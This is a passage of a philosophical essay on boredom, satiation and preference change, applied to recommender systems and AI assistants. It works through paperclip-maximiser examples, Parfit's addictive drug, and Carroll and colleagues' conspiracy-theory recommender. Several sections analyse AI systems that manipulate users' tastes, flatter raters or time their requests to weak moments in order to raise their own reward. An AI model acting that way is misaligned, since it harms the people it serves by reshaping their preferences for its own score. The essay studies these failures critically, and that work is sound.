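
Suppose a machine is designed only to make paperclips, and its best method makes 90 a day. An untried method has a 10% chance of making 100 a day and a 90% chance of making 50, for an average of 55. Trying it for one day therefore means an expected loss of 35 paperclips. If it works, it yields 10 extra on every later day, so the expected gain is one paperclip per remaining day. The test is worthwhile only if more than 35 days remain after it. Once the machine has no promising methods left to try, it repeats the best one, and the repetition doesn't make later days any less valuable in its calculation. Yudkowsky's *Value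 Is Fragile* (2009) applies the same reasoning to a mind that has every human value except boredom, which ends up replaying one perfect experience until the end of time.

Critics think this machine's world is unrealistically small. In a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one commenter argued that a purely instrumental dislike of repetition need not lead to a worthless future, and that exploring first and then settling into tedium makes little sense for a task as large as spreading through a galaxy. Readers of *Value Is Fragile* added that an agent with serious rivals would have to keep learning, so it could settle into a routine only if it had an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.

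The critics are probably right that capable agents would explore a lot. But the paperclip machine would explore alloys and factory layouts, and it would compose music only if doing so helped sell paperclips. An agent that explores for its own ends has no reason to supply the novelty that someone else wants. Recommenders have a smaller version of the same problem, because an exploration bonus fades once the system can predict Mara's reactions, even if she wants something new as much as before.

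### Taking boredom out of the person

*Utopic Nightmares*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests the opposite policy of editing boredom out of people or letting them control when they feel it. Boredom was useful in the environment that shaped humans, partly because it drove discovery. In a rich and safe enough future, new discoveries might add very little to people's lives, but boredom would still hurt. People already manage their emotions, for example by avoiding company that makes them miserable. If controlling boredom removed the excitement of not knowing what comes next, a further edit could restore it.

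Switching boredom off deserves more serious consideration than it usually gets. If boredom is only a painful signal, endless entertainment is an inefficient way to relieve it, because the boredom keeps coming back. A patient who must lie still for four months has no use for an urge to get up and explore. A doctor who could switch that urge off would be doing her a kindness, especially if it could be switched back on when she went home.

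*Against Against Boredom* replies with a toy model. Let $V_t$ be the number of future states that an agent can still reach at time $t$, roughly how many options it has. Its feeling at that moment is

$$R_t = V_{t+1} - V_t + c$$

so gaining options feels good and losing them feels bad. When the agent gets stuck, $V$ stops changing and the feeling is just $c$. For humans $c$ seems to be well below zero, which is why being stuck is unpleasant. Raising $c$ from −1 to +1 would turn boredom into bliss without giving the agent a single new option. The essay concludes that removing boredom improves people's feelings and leaves their well-being where it was.

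That conclusion depends on equating well-being with options, which a defender of editing would reject. The hospital patient has the same few options whether or not she is miserable, and relieving her misery surely does her some good. The essay argues more persuasively that a negative $c$ pushes the agent out of situations that are better than anything nearby but worse than something further away. Simulated annealing is similar, in that a search sometimes accepts a worse solution to reach a better one. If Mara never tired of techno, she might never discover that she would have loved jazz more. A defender of *Utopic Nightmares* can answer that people in such a future would know where the best experiences were, but, as one commenter said, the way to recognise a local peak is to walk away from it.

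Suppose a clinic erases Mara's memory of her favourite detective novel every night. Each day she reads it as if for the first time and is gripped until the last page. She keeps her capacity for boredom, but nothing triggers it. A defender of editing should approve, because Mara never suffers and keeps the thrill of a first reading. So should the satiation planner, since erasure is the fastest possible recovery. Yudkowsky would object, because in *Value Is Fragile* he describes a mind that falsely feels it is meeting incredible novelty, and he calls the resulting future boring and repetitive.

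Many people have wished they could read a favourite book for the first time again, and erasing their memory of it once might make a lovely present. Doing so a thousand times in a row seems much worse, although every day is as good as the first. The loss is visible only when the days are considered together. Mara never compares the book with another by the same author or notices on a second reading how the writer hid the clue. And because she doesn't know that she has read it before, she can't object to reading it a thousand times.

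The objection weakens if the book takes an hour and the rest of her day is varied and remembered, because the erasure is then just a small daily pleasure. So the example supports the claim that a good life needs some real novelty, but not the stronger claim that every repeated pleasure is a waste. It also shows that keeping boredom is not enough, since boredom can steer people away from repetition only if they remember what they have done. If the clips in Mara's feed are so forgettable that she can't recall yesterday's, the effect is uncomfortably close to the clinic's erasure.

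### Whether a long life runs out of interests

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a long enough life would make boredom a serious problem, even if nobody tampered with the person's mind. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who drank an elixir of life and is now 342. Everything has become joyless to her, and she refuses to take the elixir again.

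Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up. Wanting to avoid toothache doesn't count, because it matters only if one is going to be alive anyway. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, he concluded that people would run out of categorical desires if their characters stayed basically the same. If their characters changed enough to supply new desires, Williams doubted that they would have a reason to look forward to those lives as their own. *Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) describes this as a dilemma between torturous boredom and a future that one's present self could never experience. It suggests a way out by questioning Williams's assumption that avoiding boredom requires novel experiences, since repeated ones can give pleasure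 too.

John Martin Fischer had developed that reply in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). Some pleasures exhaust themselves, as when a person climbs a mountain to prove that she can and then has no wish to do it again. Others are repeatable, such as good meals, music, sex and prayer. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises the argument as saying that repeatable pleasures need to be suitably spread over time, and that Williams gave no good reason to think they would then run out. Sternberg, the host of a podcast on death and meaning, takes Fischer to be hinting that repetition can't exhaust anything intrinsically valuable, though he thinks an immortal life would still lack many goods that mortals enjoy.

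Fischer in effect assumes that satiation recovers completely. If each repetition permanently removed just 1% of a pleasure, 37% would remain after a hundred repetitions and less than 1% after five hundred, however well a planner spaced them. Some pleasures seem to last through far more repetitions than that. Someone who has enjoyed singing in a choir every week for fifty years has done it about 2,600 times. But fifty years is very short compared with for ever, so this evidence supports Fischer only for lives about as long as ours.

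Another reply is that some desires have no end. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and might never finish. Yudkowsky argues in *Complex Novelty* that learning uses up fun because nobody can have the same insight twice. A second Rubik's Cube is less exciting than the first. But solving the first also makes it easier to invent group theory, so problems that were impossible become merely hard. He thinks the supply of such problems grows much faster than anyone could use it up. One reader couldn't see why solving the umpteenth irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than carving another table leg. That objection seems right to an extent, because an endless supply of lessons helps only if people care about what they learn.

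Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), separates boredom from interestingness. Boredom is a feeling that a sufficiently advanced society could switch off. Interestingness is a property of people's activities and lives, so changing their feelings doesn't secure it. Peer, for example, is never bored, but his table legs may still be uninteresting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom's worst case for a society that advanced is safe, permanent artificial bliss, and he urges readers not to dismiss it by reflex.

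How soon a life runs out of interesting things depends on what counts as interesting. Bostrom observes that if only profound discoveries count, most people are past their peak by nursery school. An infant learns that objects still exist when they are out of sight, and few adults discover anything as important again. That standard seems too high, since it would make nearly every adult life dull. If the details of a friendship or a garden also count, people have far more left to discover. To keep Mara's life interesting, an assistant would have to choose a standard, and it couldn't tell from her skips which one to use.

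### Finding the right amount of the unknown

"Novelty that teaches" is too vague for a machine to optimise, but research on curiosity offers more precise versions. In *The Psychology of Curiosity*, George Loewenstein (1994) proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Someone who knows 47 of the 50 American state capitals is likely to think of herself as missing three and want to look them up, whereas someone who knows only three is likely to think of herself as knowing three. In an experiment he describes, people clicked on blank squares on a screen to reveal what lay behind them, and they clicked on more squares when each one hid part of a single large animal than when each hid a different animal.

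If Loewenstein is right, completely unfamiliar music may not interest Mara because she doesn't know enough to notice what she is missing. A jazz version of a techno track she loves would give her a better start. But he also regarded curiosity as a kind of deprivation, and a system can create that feeling about worthless things, as a headline does when it withholds a celebrity's name. Strongly wanting an answer is therefore poor evidence that the answer is worth having.

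In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin (2012) measured attention in 72 infants aged seven and eight months. In two experiments, the infants watched animations in which objects appeared in sequences that ranged from monotonous to erratic, and the researchers recorded when each infant looked away. A simple statistical model learned from the same sequence and estimated the probability $p$ of each event given those before it. The researchers defined an event's complexity as $-\log_2 p$, so less probable events scored higher.

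Suppose there are three boxes and the model starts as if an object had already appeared once from each. If the next nine objects all come from the first box, the model gives that box a probability of 10/12. A tenth appearance there then has a complexity of 0.26 bits, while an appearance from another box has a complexity of 3.58 bits. If the nine objects are instead split five, three and one among the boxes, another object from the second box has a complexity of 1.58 bits. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising, and they kept watching when it was in between.

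This fits the idea that infants avoid both what they already know and what they can't yet learn. But the evidence is about attention, which is not the same as enjoyment or benefit. The right amount of complexity also depends on the learner. Music that is too erratic for Mara today could be ideal after she has heard ten similar pieces, so a system has to keep updating its estimate of the right level for her.

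### The noisy television and learning progress

Programmers have tried to build curiosity into artificial agents by rewarding them for prediction error. The agent predicts what it will see next and gets a larger reward when it is wrong, which sends it towards places it doesn't yet understand. This often works well, but if a television in the agent's world shows random noise, the agent can never predict the next picture and may watch indefinitely. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel at random. The agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly than it did without the television.

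In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed, as a remedy, rewarding the agent for improving its predictions, a quantity called learning progress. Suppose Mara listens to a recording of freshly generated static, an old favourite and an Indian raga, five times each. The table gives her average prediction error in bits per note or sound.

| Listening | Static | Old favourite | Raga |
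|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Total error | 20.0 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| Total progress | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

A system that rewarded error would play her static, while one that rewarded progress would play the raga. Her progress falls from 0.8 after the first listening to 0.1 after the fourth, so the second system would then move on to something else. Rewarding progress therefore produces the kind of boredom that Yudkowsky praises.

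Schmidhuber later expressed the idea through compression. A pattern is a way of describing something more briefly, so the reward for finding one is the number of bits it saves:

$$\text{reward} = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Here $h$ is everything the learner has experienced, and $C(p,h)$ is the number of bits needed to store that history using the method $p$, including the bits needed to describe $p$. The history is the same in both terms, so new data alone can't produce a reward.

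Suppose Mara has heard ten blues songs of twelve bars each, with one of three chords in every bar. Storing all the chords separately takes about 190 bits. Once she notices that the ten songs share one pattern, she needs only 19 bits for the pattern and a few more to record that it repeats, which saves well over 150 bits. An eleventh song with the same chords saves nothing further. Neither does a remix that changes only the timbre, because it adds details to store but no new pattern. The formula therefore gives a precise reason not to count a game as new when only the shade of its pixels has changed.

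People seem to track something like this. In *Humans Monitor Learning Progress in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), people chose freely among four learning activities, one of which was random and impossible to learn. The models that best explained their choices included both their learning progress and how well they were already doing. But participants were choosing games for a short time in an experiment, so the results may not apply to how people choose to spend their evenings.

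### What learning progress leaves out

Schmidhuber's reward measures the agent's own learning, but an assistant would need to know how much Mara has learned, which it can't tell from what she plays and skips. It could ask her to guess what comes next in a piece of music, but few people want to be quizzed while they listen. A designer could easily use the system's progress in predicting Mara as a substitute for her learning, but the assistant would then experiment on her without teaching her anything.

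A daily score would also fail to show what is wrong with the clinic. Mara learns as much from the detective novel on the thousandth day as on the first, so her progress would look excellent. Comparing what she knows now with the most she has ever known would fix this, but would give her no credit for relearning a language she had forgotten. Slow subjects are also a problem, because someone learning the violin may make almost no measurable progress for weeks, and a system that relied on these scores would move her on to something easier.

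Even a perfect measure of learning progress would leave out much of what people enjoy. When Mara is ill, she watches a film she knows by heart, which comforts her because nothing in it can go wrong. Her family sings the same carols every December. New carols might teach them more, but the old ones connect this year with earlier ones, when people who have since died sang them too. Both the film and the carols would score about zero, as would Fischer's repeatable pleasures.

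Rereading is harder to classify. Mara may return to a novel at forty and notice how unhappy the mother is, which she missed at fifteen. That is learning, and a good measure would detect it. She may also want the book to be exactly as she remembers it. A defender of the fourth view could exempt comfort and ritual, as Yudkowsky exempts breathing, but the exemption would cover a large part of ordinary life. Learning progress works better for choosing between two unfamiliar records than for deciding how many evenings Mara should spend on unfamiliar records.

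## Serving what the person endorses and limiting the system's influence

An assistant can't use learning progress to work out how many evenings Mara should spend on unfamiliar records, but Mara may well have an opinion. On the fifth view, the system should follow the opinion she reaches when she thinks about her listening as a whole, even if what she picks at midnight conflicts with it.

The system should also gain nothing by changing her tastes. Neither real-time reward nor planning for satiation guarantees this, because both give it credit for satisfying desires it has created.

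### A drug that never runs out

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. The person then wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't unpleasant at first, but it becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour. The injection brings no pleasure. The person has an ample lifetime supply, so they can satisfy the desire at once every morning and spend the rest of each day as before.

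Most people would refuse this offer, and would regret the addiction if someone forced it on them. Yet a theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the injection makes them better off. Suppose each morning's craving has a strength of 10 and the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2. Every day the person satisfies the first and fails to satisfy the second, for a net gain of 8, or 2,920 a year.

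One could try to repair the theory by excluding any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because it implies that agony isn't bad for the person suffering it. Someone in agony strongly wants it to stop, but she would prefer not to have that desire, since without it she would not be in pain. The repaired theory would therefore exclude her desire.

His own answer is to count only global preferences, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict has a global preference not to be addicted. The morning cravings are not counted separately, because the person already took them into account in forming that preference. Counting only global preferences also helps with a problem about quantity. If satisfied desires simply add up, a long enough life of small daily pleasures is better than fifty superb years, and enough mildly amusing clips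 are better than the best film Mara will ever see.

This answer works well for the drug because the addict never comes to approve of it, but some changes also make the person approve of them. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, describes a billionaire who offers a person a new city, new friends and a new career that she doesn't want. She may never see her old friends or family again, but a "complacency pill" will gradually make her want the new life and stop missing the old one. Once the pill has worked, she will endorse her new life on reflection. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues that such a pill could still be bad for someone who would rather honour her present attachments, even if it raised her well-being over her lifetime.

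Users saying in a survey that they are glad of what a system did for them is weak evidence that it did them good. Parfit makes a similar point with a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. A person might never regret either choice, so her lack of regret can't show that she made the better one. He suggests comparing how glad she would be in each case. That seems reasonable for choosing how to spend an evening, but a system that can alter how glad people feel would pass the test by making them very glad.

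### When the reward function itself changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. A standard Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. Their dynamic-reward version adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's frame of mind, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her tastes, beliefs and emotions. It has two main parts:

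$$R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

A person in frame of mind $\theta$ gives a score when action $a_t$ moves the world from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$. The probability of each possible next state and next frame of mind depends on $a_t$, so the system's actions can change the frame of mind of the person who will judge them.

Satiation alone need not cause trouble here, because Mara can hold the same view about when a song should next play whether she is fresh or tired of it. Carroll and colleagues are concerned with cases in which no single plan is best from every frame of mind the person could end up in.

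In the main example, a recommender can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at +10. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the recommender then leaves him alone for one step, he returns to his original preferences.

Real-time reward scores each step by Bob's frame of mind at that step and adds up the scores:

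$$R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+R_{\theta_2}(s_2,a_2,s_3)+\dots+R_{\theta_H}(s_H,a_H,s_{H+1})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the system plans for. Leaving Bob alone throughout earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns −100 on the first step and +100 on every later step.

| Steps | Always leave alone | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
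| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

For plans of three or more steps, influencing Bob at every step scores highest. Mixed plans score lower because they lose 100 points with every switch between the two actions. The original Bob would score the ten-step plan at −1,000, but the total includes his objection only once, because the first step changes him so that he no longer objects.

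The same numbers could describe a video feed. Suppose Mara enjoys calm clips and dislikes frantic ones, but an evening of frantic clips makes calm ones seem dull. To maximize its total score, the feed should serve frantic clips every evening, even though they will annoy her on the first. If a still more frantic level would score −100 on the first evening and 110 after that, moving up would lose 200 points on the first evening and gain 10 on each later one, so it would raise the total if more than 20 evenings follow. Mara would rate almost every evening highly but need more and more frantic clips. Whether real feeds change people this way is an empirical question, but this objective would reward a feed for doing so.

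Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two frames of mind, a one-way change between them and no randomness. If the person's average score per step can be higher after the change than the best average possible without it, real-time reward will favour the change over a long enough horizon, because the initial loss occurs only once.

Real-time reward can't be defended by saying that −100 understates how much the original Bob hated the prospect. The same argument would allow a higher score for the later Bob's enthusiasm, and both scores could be raised without limit. The defense also fails when the original and influenced selves agree. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and at 25 and 20 afterward. She prefers inaction by 5 points both times, but over ten steps the system would influence her nine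 times and then stop, because her higher scores after being influenced bring the total to 185, compared with 50 for inaction throughout.

A short horizon doesn't reliably prevent influence either. Clickbait gets clicks in a single step, and the resulting loss of trust shows up only over a longer horizon. A system's horizon may also be longer than it appears. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by how long it predicted the whole session would last. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as one that plans ahead.

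### Scoring everything by the first preferences

One remedy is to record what the person wants at the start and score everything by that. The system then gets no credit for creating new desires, but it also gets none for helping the person discover something she would love. Suppose Mara now rates techno 8 and jazz 3, but would rate jazz 9 after hearing twenty good jazz tracks. The assistant keeps using her initial rating of 3 for jazz, so it never plays her any.

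The assistant might even have a reason to prevent the discovery. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which people come to like whichever task they do. One player cares only about the team's score and delivering finished soups. While crossing the kitchen, she could raise the score by dropping an onion into a pot, with almost no extra effort. But she would then start to enjoy handling onions and deliver fewer soups, which is a worse outcome by her original preferences. A robot that served those preferences would block her way to the onions.

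This is preference lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he loses interest, it will draw him back. Asking him again every few months may not help, because as long as the system keeps him in that frame of mind, he will ask for more of the same.

Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that the person stays the same. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he became one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him, even as he rated each step of that life at −10.

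### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Can it permit unwanted influence? | Does it end in inaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes, if the new tastes score higher | Not usually |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes, even over one step | Not usually |
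| Initial reward | The person at the start | Yes, and it can lock tastes in | Sometimes |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the system | Yes, if those tastes favour it | Sometimes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how her tastes develop | No | Often |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later steps | Yes, as with clickbait | Sometimes |
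| Privileged reward | One frame of mind that the designer considers correct | Yes, especially if the designer chooses badly | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every frame of mind the person could reach | No, by the standards of those frames of mind | Often |

The final-reward objective does badly with Bob because a single exposure changes him into someone who scores that exposure at +100. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard RLHF, where raters judge an answer after reading it, so a chatbot can score higher by flattering or persuading them.

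ParetoUD, which stands for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, is their own proposal. It accepts a plan $\pi$ only if

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the plan's expected total score as judged from $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the plan of doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that no other passing plan can improve on for one frame of mind without making another worse off. It does allow some influence. If Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is worst, the system may encourage either career. With Bob, however, any exposure lowers the original Bob's total, so only inaction passes.

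Most discoveries in music would probably fail too. If one version of Mara would be even slightly annoyed by a jazz track, she can veto it, however many other versions would love it. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a music assistant. It could mean falling silent, playing songs at random or repeating her old playlists, and each choice sets a different standard for judging everything else the assistant might do.

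Another example suggests that no formula of this kind will be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once energised she will be glad of it and want more. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob, so a rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, even though many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. A designer therefore has to consider what kind of change the system causes and how it does so.

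### Separating guidance from manipulation

People have preferences about their own preferences, often called meta-preferences. Someone may want to care less about celebrity gossip or to learn to like opera. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish these from preferences about how one's tastes form in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. Mara might be happy to come to love opera because a friend explained it to her, but object if an app got her there by slipping arias between songs when it detected that she was lonely.

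Using meta-preferences would work well in the case of Parfit's drug, and it would distinguish Bob from Diana if Diana wants to become someone who exercises. But Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary desire. Mara may vaguely wish she were the sort of person who listens to string quartets, but an assistant that gave this wish too much weight would fill her evenings with music she doesn't enjoy. The calm, fully informed self also isn't always the authentic one, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

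Another test is whether the person gave informed consent. Franklin and colleagues cite the argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they can't understand. On this account, learning and deliberate self-improvement are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not. An assistant could tell Mara that it plans to play some jazz each evening for a month to see whether she comes to like it. She can't know in advance what it would be like to love jazz, so her consent is never fully informed, but she can understand the method and stop the trial. A general statement that "recommendations may affect your preferences" would tell her much less.

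It is also possible to compare how a person's tastes develop with how they would have developed without the system. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a budget for influence. If $\theta_t$ describes her preferences at time $t$, the distance between her expected preferences under the system's plan $\pi$ and under a baseline $\pi_0$ is

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

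The sum of these distances must stay below a budget $B$, and each distance must stay below a limit $\delta_{\max}$. Suppose Mara's preferred intensity would stay at 3 out of 10 without the feed but rises by 0.2 a week with it, reaching 4.0 after five weeks. The weekly distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, which sum to 3 and use up a budget of 3.

Under this formula, if her taste then stays at 4, each further week still adds 1 to the total, although her taste is no longer changing. A lasting love of jazz would eventually use up any fixed budget in the same way. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far her tastes may be from the baseline, however slowly they got there. Limiting how much the distance grows each week would be closer to what they intend.

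The baseline is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Nobody can observe what Mara would have liked without the feed, although a company could estimate what users would like on average without it by withholding it from some of them at random. And if she is already addicted to something, the baseline is continued addiction, so the budget would restrict a system that helped her recover. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate in such cases. They suggest adapting the baseline to the setting, so an educational system, for example, might be compared with a human tutor.

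They also require that the person endorse the outcome from her final frame of mind. Used alone, this requirement would have the same fault as final reward, because the complacency pill would easily pass it. Another of their rules, more useful against manipulation, forbids a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate when their preferences depend on those beliefs. A feed that falsely convinced Mara that all her friends watched frantic clips would break this rule, even if she was pleased with the result. But the rule would not cover a feed that changed her tastes through exposure alone, without telling her anything false.

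### Norms for the system's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the search for the right preferences to satisfy is partly misguided. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change with time and context. Some values are also hard to compare on a common scale. Mara may be unable to say how many pleasant evenings would make up for losing her curiosity, but a reward function would still put a number on it.

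Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow norms suited to its role, and that everyone the system affects should have a say in setting them. A narrow tool would meet standards for its task, while a general assistant would aim to be a good assistant. They still see a place for learned rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another.

Human roles show how this might work. People expect a nightclub DJ to raise the intensity through the evening, but they would be appalled if a sleep therapist did so. A good teacher changes what pupils enjoy, and nobody thinks the pupils' original tastes should have prevented this. Roles can explain why it is acceptable for a trainer to nudge Diana, if she hired one, but not for a news service to convert Bob. They give designers context that the numbers in the two examples lack.

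Role norms are hard to apply to recommenders because recommenders have no settled role. A music assistant is something like a DJ, a librarian and a shop assistant on commission, and the norms for these jobs conflict. The companies that run such systems would have a strong interest in which comparison people adopted. A good assistant also presumably tries to serve its user's considered wishes, so even with role norms it has to find out what those wishes are and decide what to do when they change. Norms seem most useful for ruling out methods, such as exploiting loneliness or concealing a purpose, and less useful for deciding how much of each genre to play.

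### Whether the limits are paternalistic

This could sound like an excuse for ignoring what people want. If Mara keeps choosing frantic clips, someone has to decide that those choices don't express her real preferences. That person will probably be a designer, whose own tastes may affect the decision. Respectable people have often regarded new pleasures as addictions. And Diana, tired on her sofa, may have good reasons for wanting to be left in peace.

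Part of the reply is that limiting the system's influence need not limit the person. If Mara asks for a frantic clip, the assistant can still play it. The limit applies to what the assistant offers unasked, and above all to whether it benefits from making her want more.

Users can also set their own limits and revise them. Mara might ask for about a fifth of her music to be unfamiliar, for nothing frantic after eleven at night, and for the system to check every few months whether this still suits her. She would then be the one restraining the system. Kanwal and Tran likewise suggest that systems could help people make commitments that keep their immediate wants in line with their longer-term ones.

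Limits that people set for themselves are hardest to handle when they later ask to change them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for the sake of her health tells her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant obeys at once, the limit fails in the situation she set it for. If it always refuses, it holds her to her earlier preference even if she has really changed her mind. A delay chosen in advance is a sensible compromise. Alice could make stricter limits take effect immediately and looser ones the next day. A craving will often pass overnight, and if she has really changed her mind, she only has to wait until the next day.

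The system must also not influence whether people relax their limits. An assistant that received more reward whenever Mara relaxed one would learn to ask her at weak moments, so its reward should not depend on her answer. Designers should choose defaults with similar care, because many people never open a settings page, and the default becomes their limit. A cautious default that is easy to change seems better than none, but it is still mildly paternalistic.

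User-set limits don't remove the problem of lock-in either. If the feed has already changed Mara, she may cheerfully raise her limit at every review. The assistant could at least give her a chance to notice the change by showing her what she asked for a year ago and how her listening has shifted since. She might still prefer her present tastes after seeing this. If nobody had deceived her and she could easily go back, it is hard to see who would have the authority to overrule her.

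## Whether clicks, ratings or forecasts show how much variety people want

Each of the five views needs evidence about how much variety a person wants, and different kinds of evidence often conflict. Mara might ask for an adventurous playlist, skip half of it, and say the next morning that she had a lovely evening. A system would estimate her desire for variety differently depending on whether it learned from her request, her skips or her later comment.

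### What a falling rating can mean

Suppose Mara rates a song 9 out of 10 on the first play and 4 on the tenth. She may be tired of it for now, or her taste may have changed for good. She may also have been in a bad mood that evening, or the fall may be partly noise, meaning she would have given a different rating five minutes later. The assistant should stop playing the song for a while if she is tired of it and remove it if her taste has changed, but a bad mood or noise is no reason to do either.

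Two more ratings would help explain the five-point fall. Suppose the assistant plays Mara another song the same evening, one she usually rates 7 and hasn't heard for weeks, and she rates it 6. Her mood probably accounts for about one point. The assistant then doesn't play the first song for a month, and when Mara hears it again on an ordinary evening, she rates it 8. Of the five points, one was mood, one has lasted, and the other three were satiation.

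Noise in her ratings could make this arithmetic unreliable. If each rating is typically off by a point, the difference between two is typically off by about 1.4, so both one-point effects could be due to chance. Averaging four ratings of each kind would halve the error, but playing the song four more times to collect them would make her more tired of it. The assistant could instead ask her twice about the same play, though she may just repeat her first answer from memory.

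A month's rest may also be too short to undo heavy satiation. In the experiment by Galak, Redden and Kruger, people who heard a favourite chorus twenty times had hardly recovered three weeks later. A month may also be long enough for her taste to change for other reasons. Recovery after a rest is therefore good evidence of satiation, but a failure to recover is only weak evidence that her taste has changed.

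If the song always comes at the end of the evening, a low rating may mean that Mara is tired of listening to anything, rather than tired of that song. Playing it early on some evenings and late on others would separate these two explanations, which the comics experiment didn't fully do.

### Whether being sated is a change of preference

Someone who wants steak only if she hasn't had it that week can turn it down on Thursday without having changed her mind. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, a short LessWrong post, gives the similar example of a person who wants oranges if and only if she has been eating apples all week.

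Economists often treat satiation this way. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, assume that tastes stay fixed and that only the time since the last helping varies. In a simplified form of their formula, a bundle of two goods is worth

$$a_1 q_1^{\,r} + a_2 q_2^{\,r}$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the quantities, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are how much the person likes each good, and $r$ rises towards 1 as the helpings move further apart in time. Suppose an orange has a value of 1 and a chocolate bar 0.8. At a single sitting, with $r$ at 0.5, two oranges are worth about 1.41 and one of each is worth 1.8. A fortnight apart, with $r$ close to 1, two oranges are worth 2 and the mixture is still worth 1.8. The same tastes call for variety at one sitting and repetition over a fortnight.

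This seems the right way to describe satiation, but with enough conditions it can describe any change. A single exposure turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, yet his preference also counts as constant if it is worded as "conspiracy theories, if someone has already shown me one". A model with that rule would predict his choices perfectly, but it wouldn't determine whether the recommender should show him the first one. The diner agrees with her rule before and after the meal, while Bob's earlier and later selves disagree about his. So a model that includes history can predict what a person will choose in each condition, but it can't determine which condition the system should bring about, because that depends on whose judgement counts.

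People can also be wrong about their own rules. The LessWrong post describes someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but sincerely predicts they will still want apples. It argues that in practice one should therefore assess preferences over time instead of at a single moment, though in theory a person could express the whole pattern at once, as a wish to follow different tastes at different times. One reader replied that many people strongly want to be able to follow their whims, including ones they can't explain, and that nobody seems to have modelled this well. An assistant could respect that wish fairly easily by letting Mara override any schedule it has made for her.

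### How much answers vary without satiation

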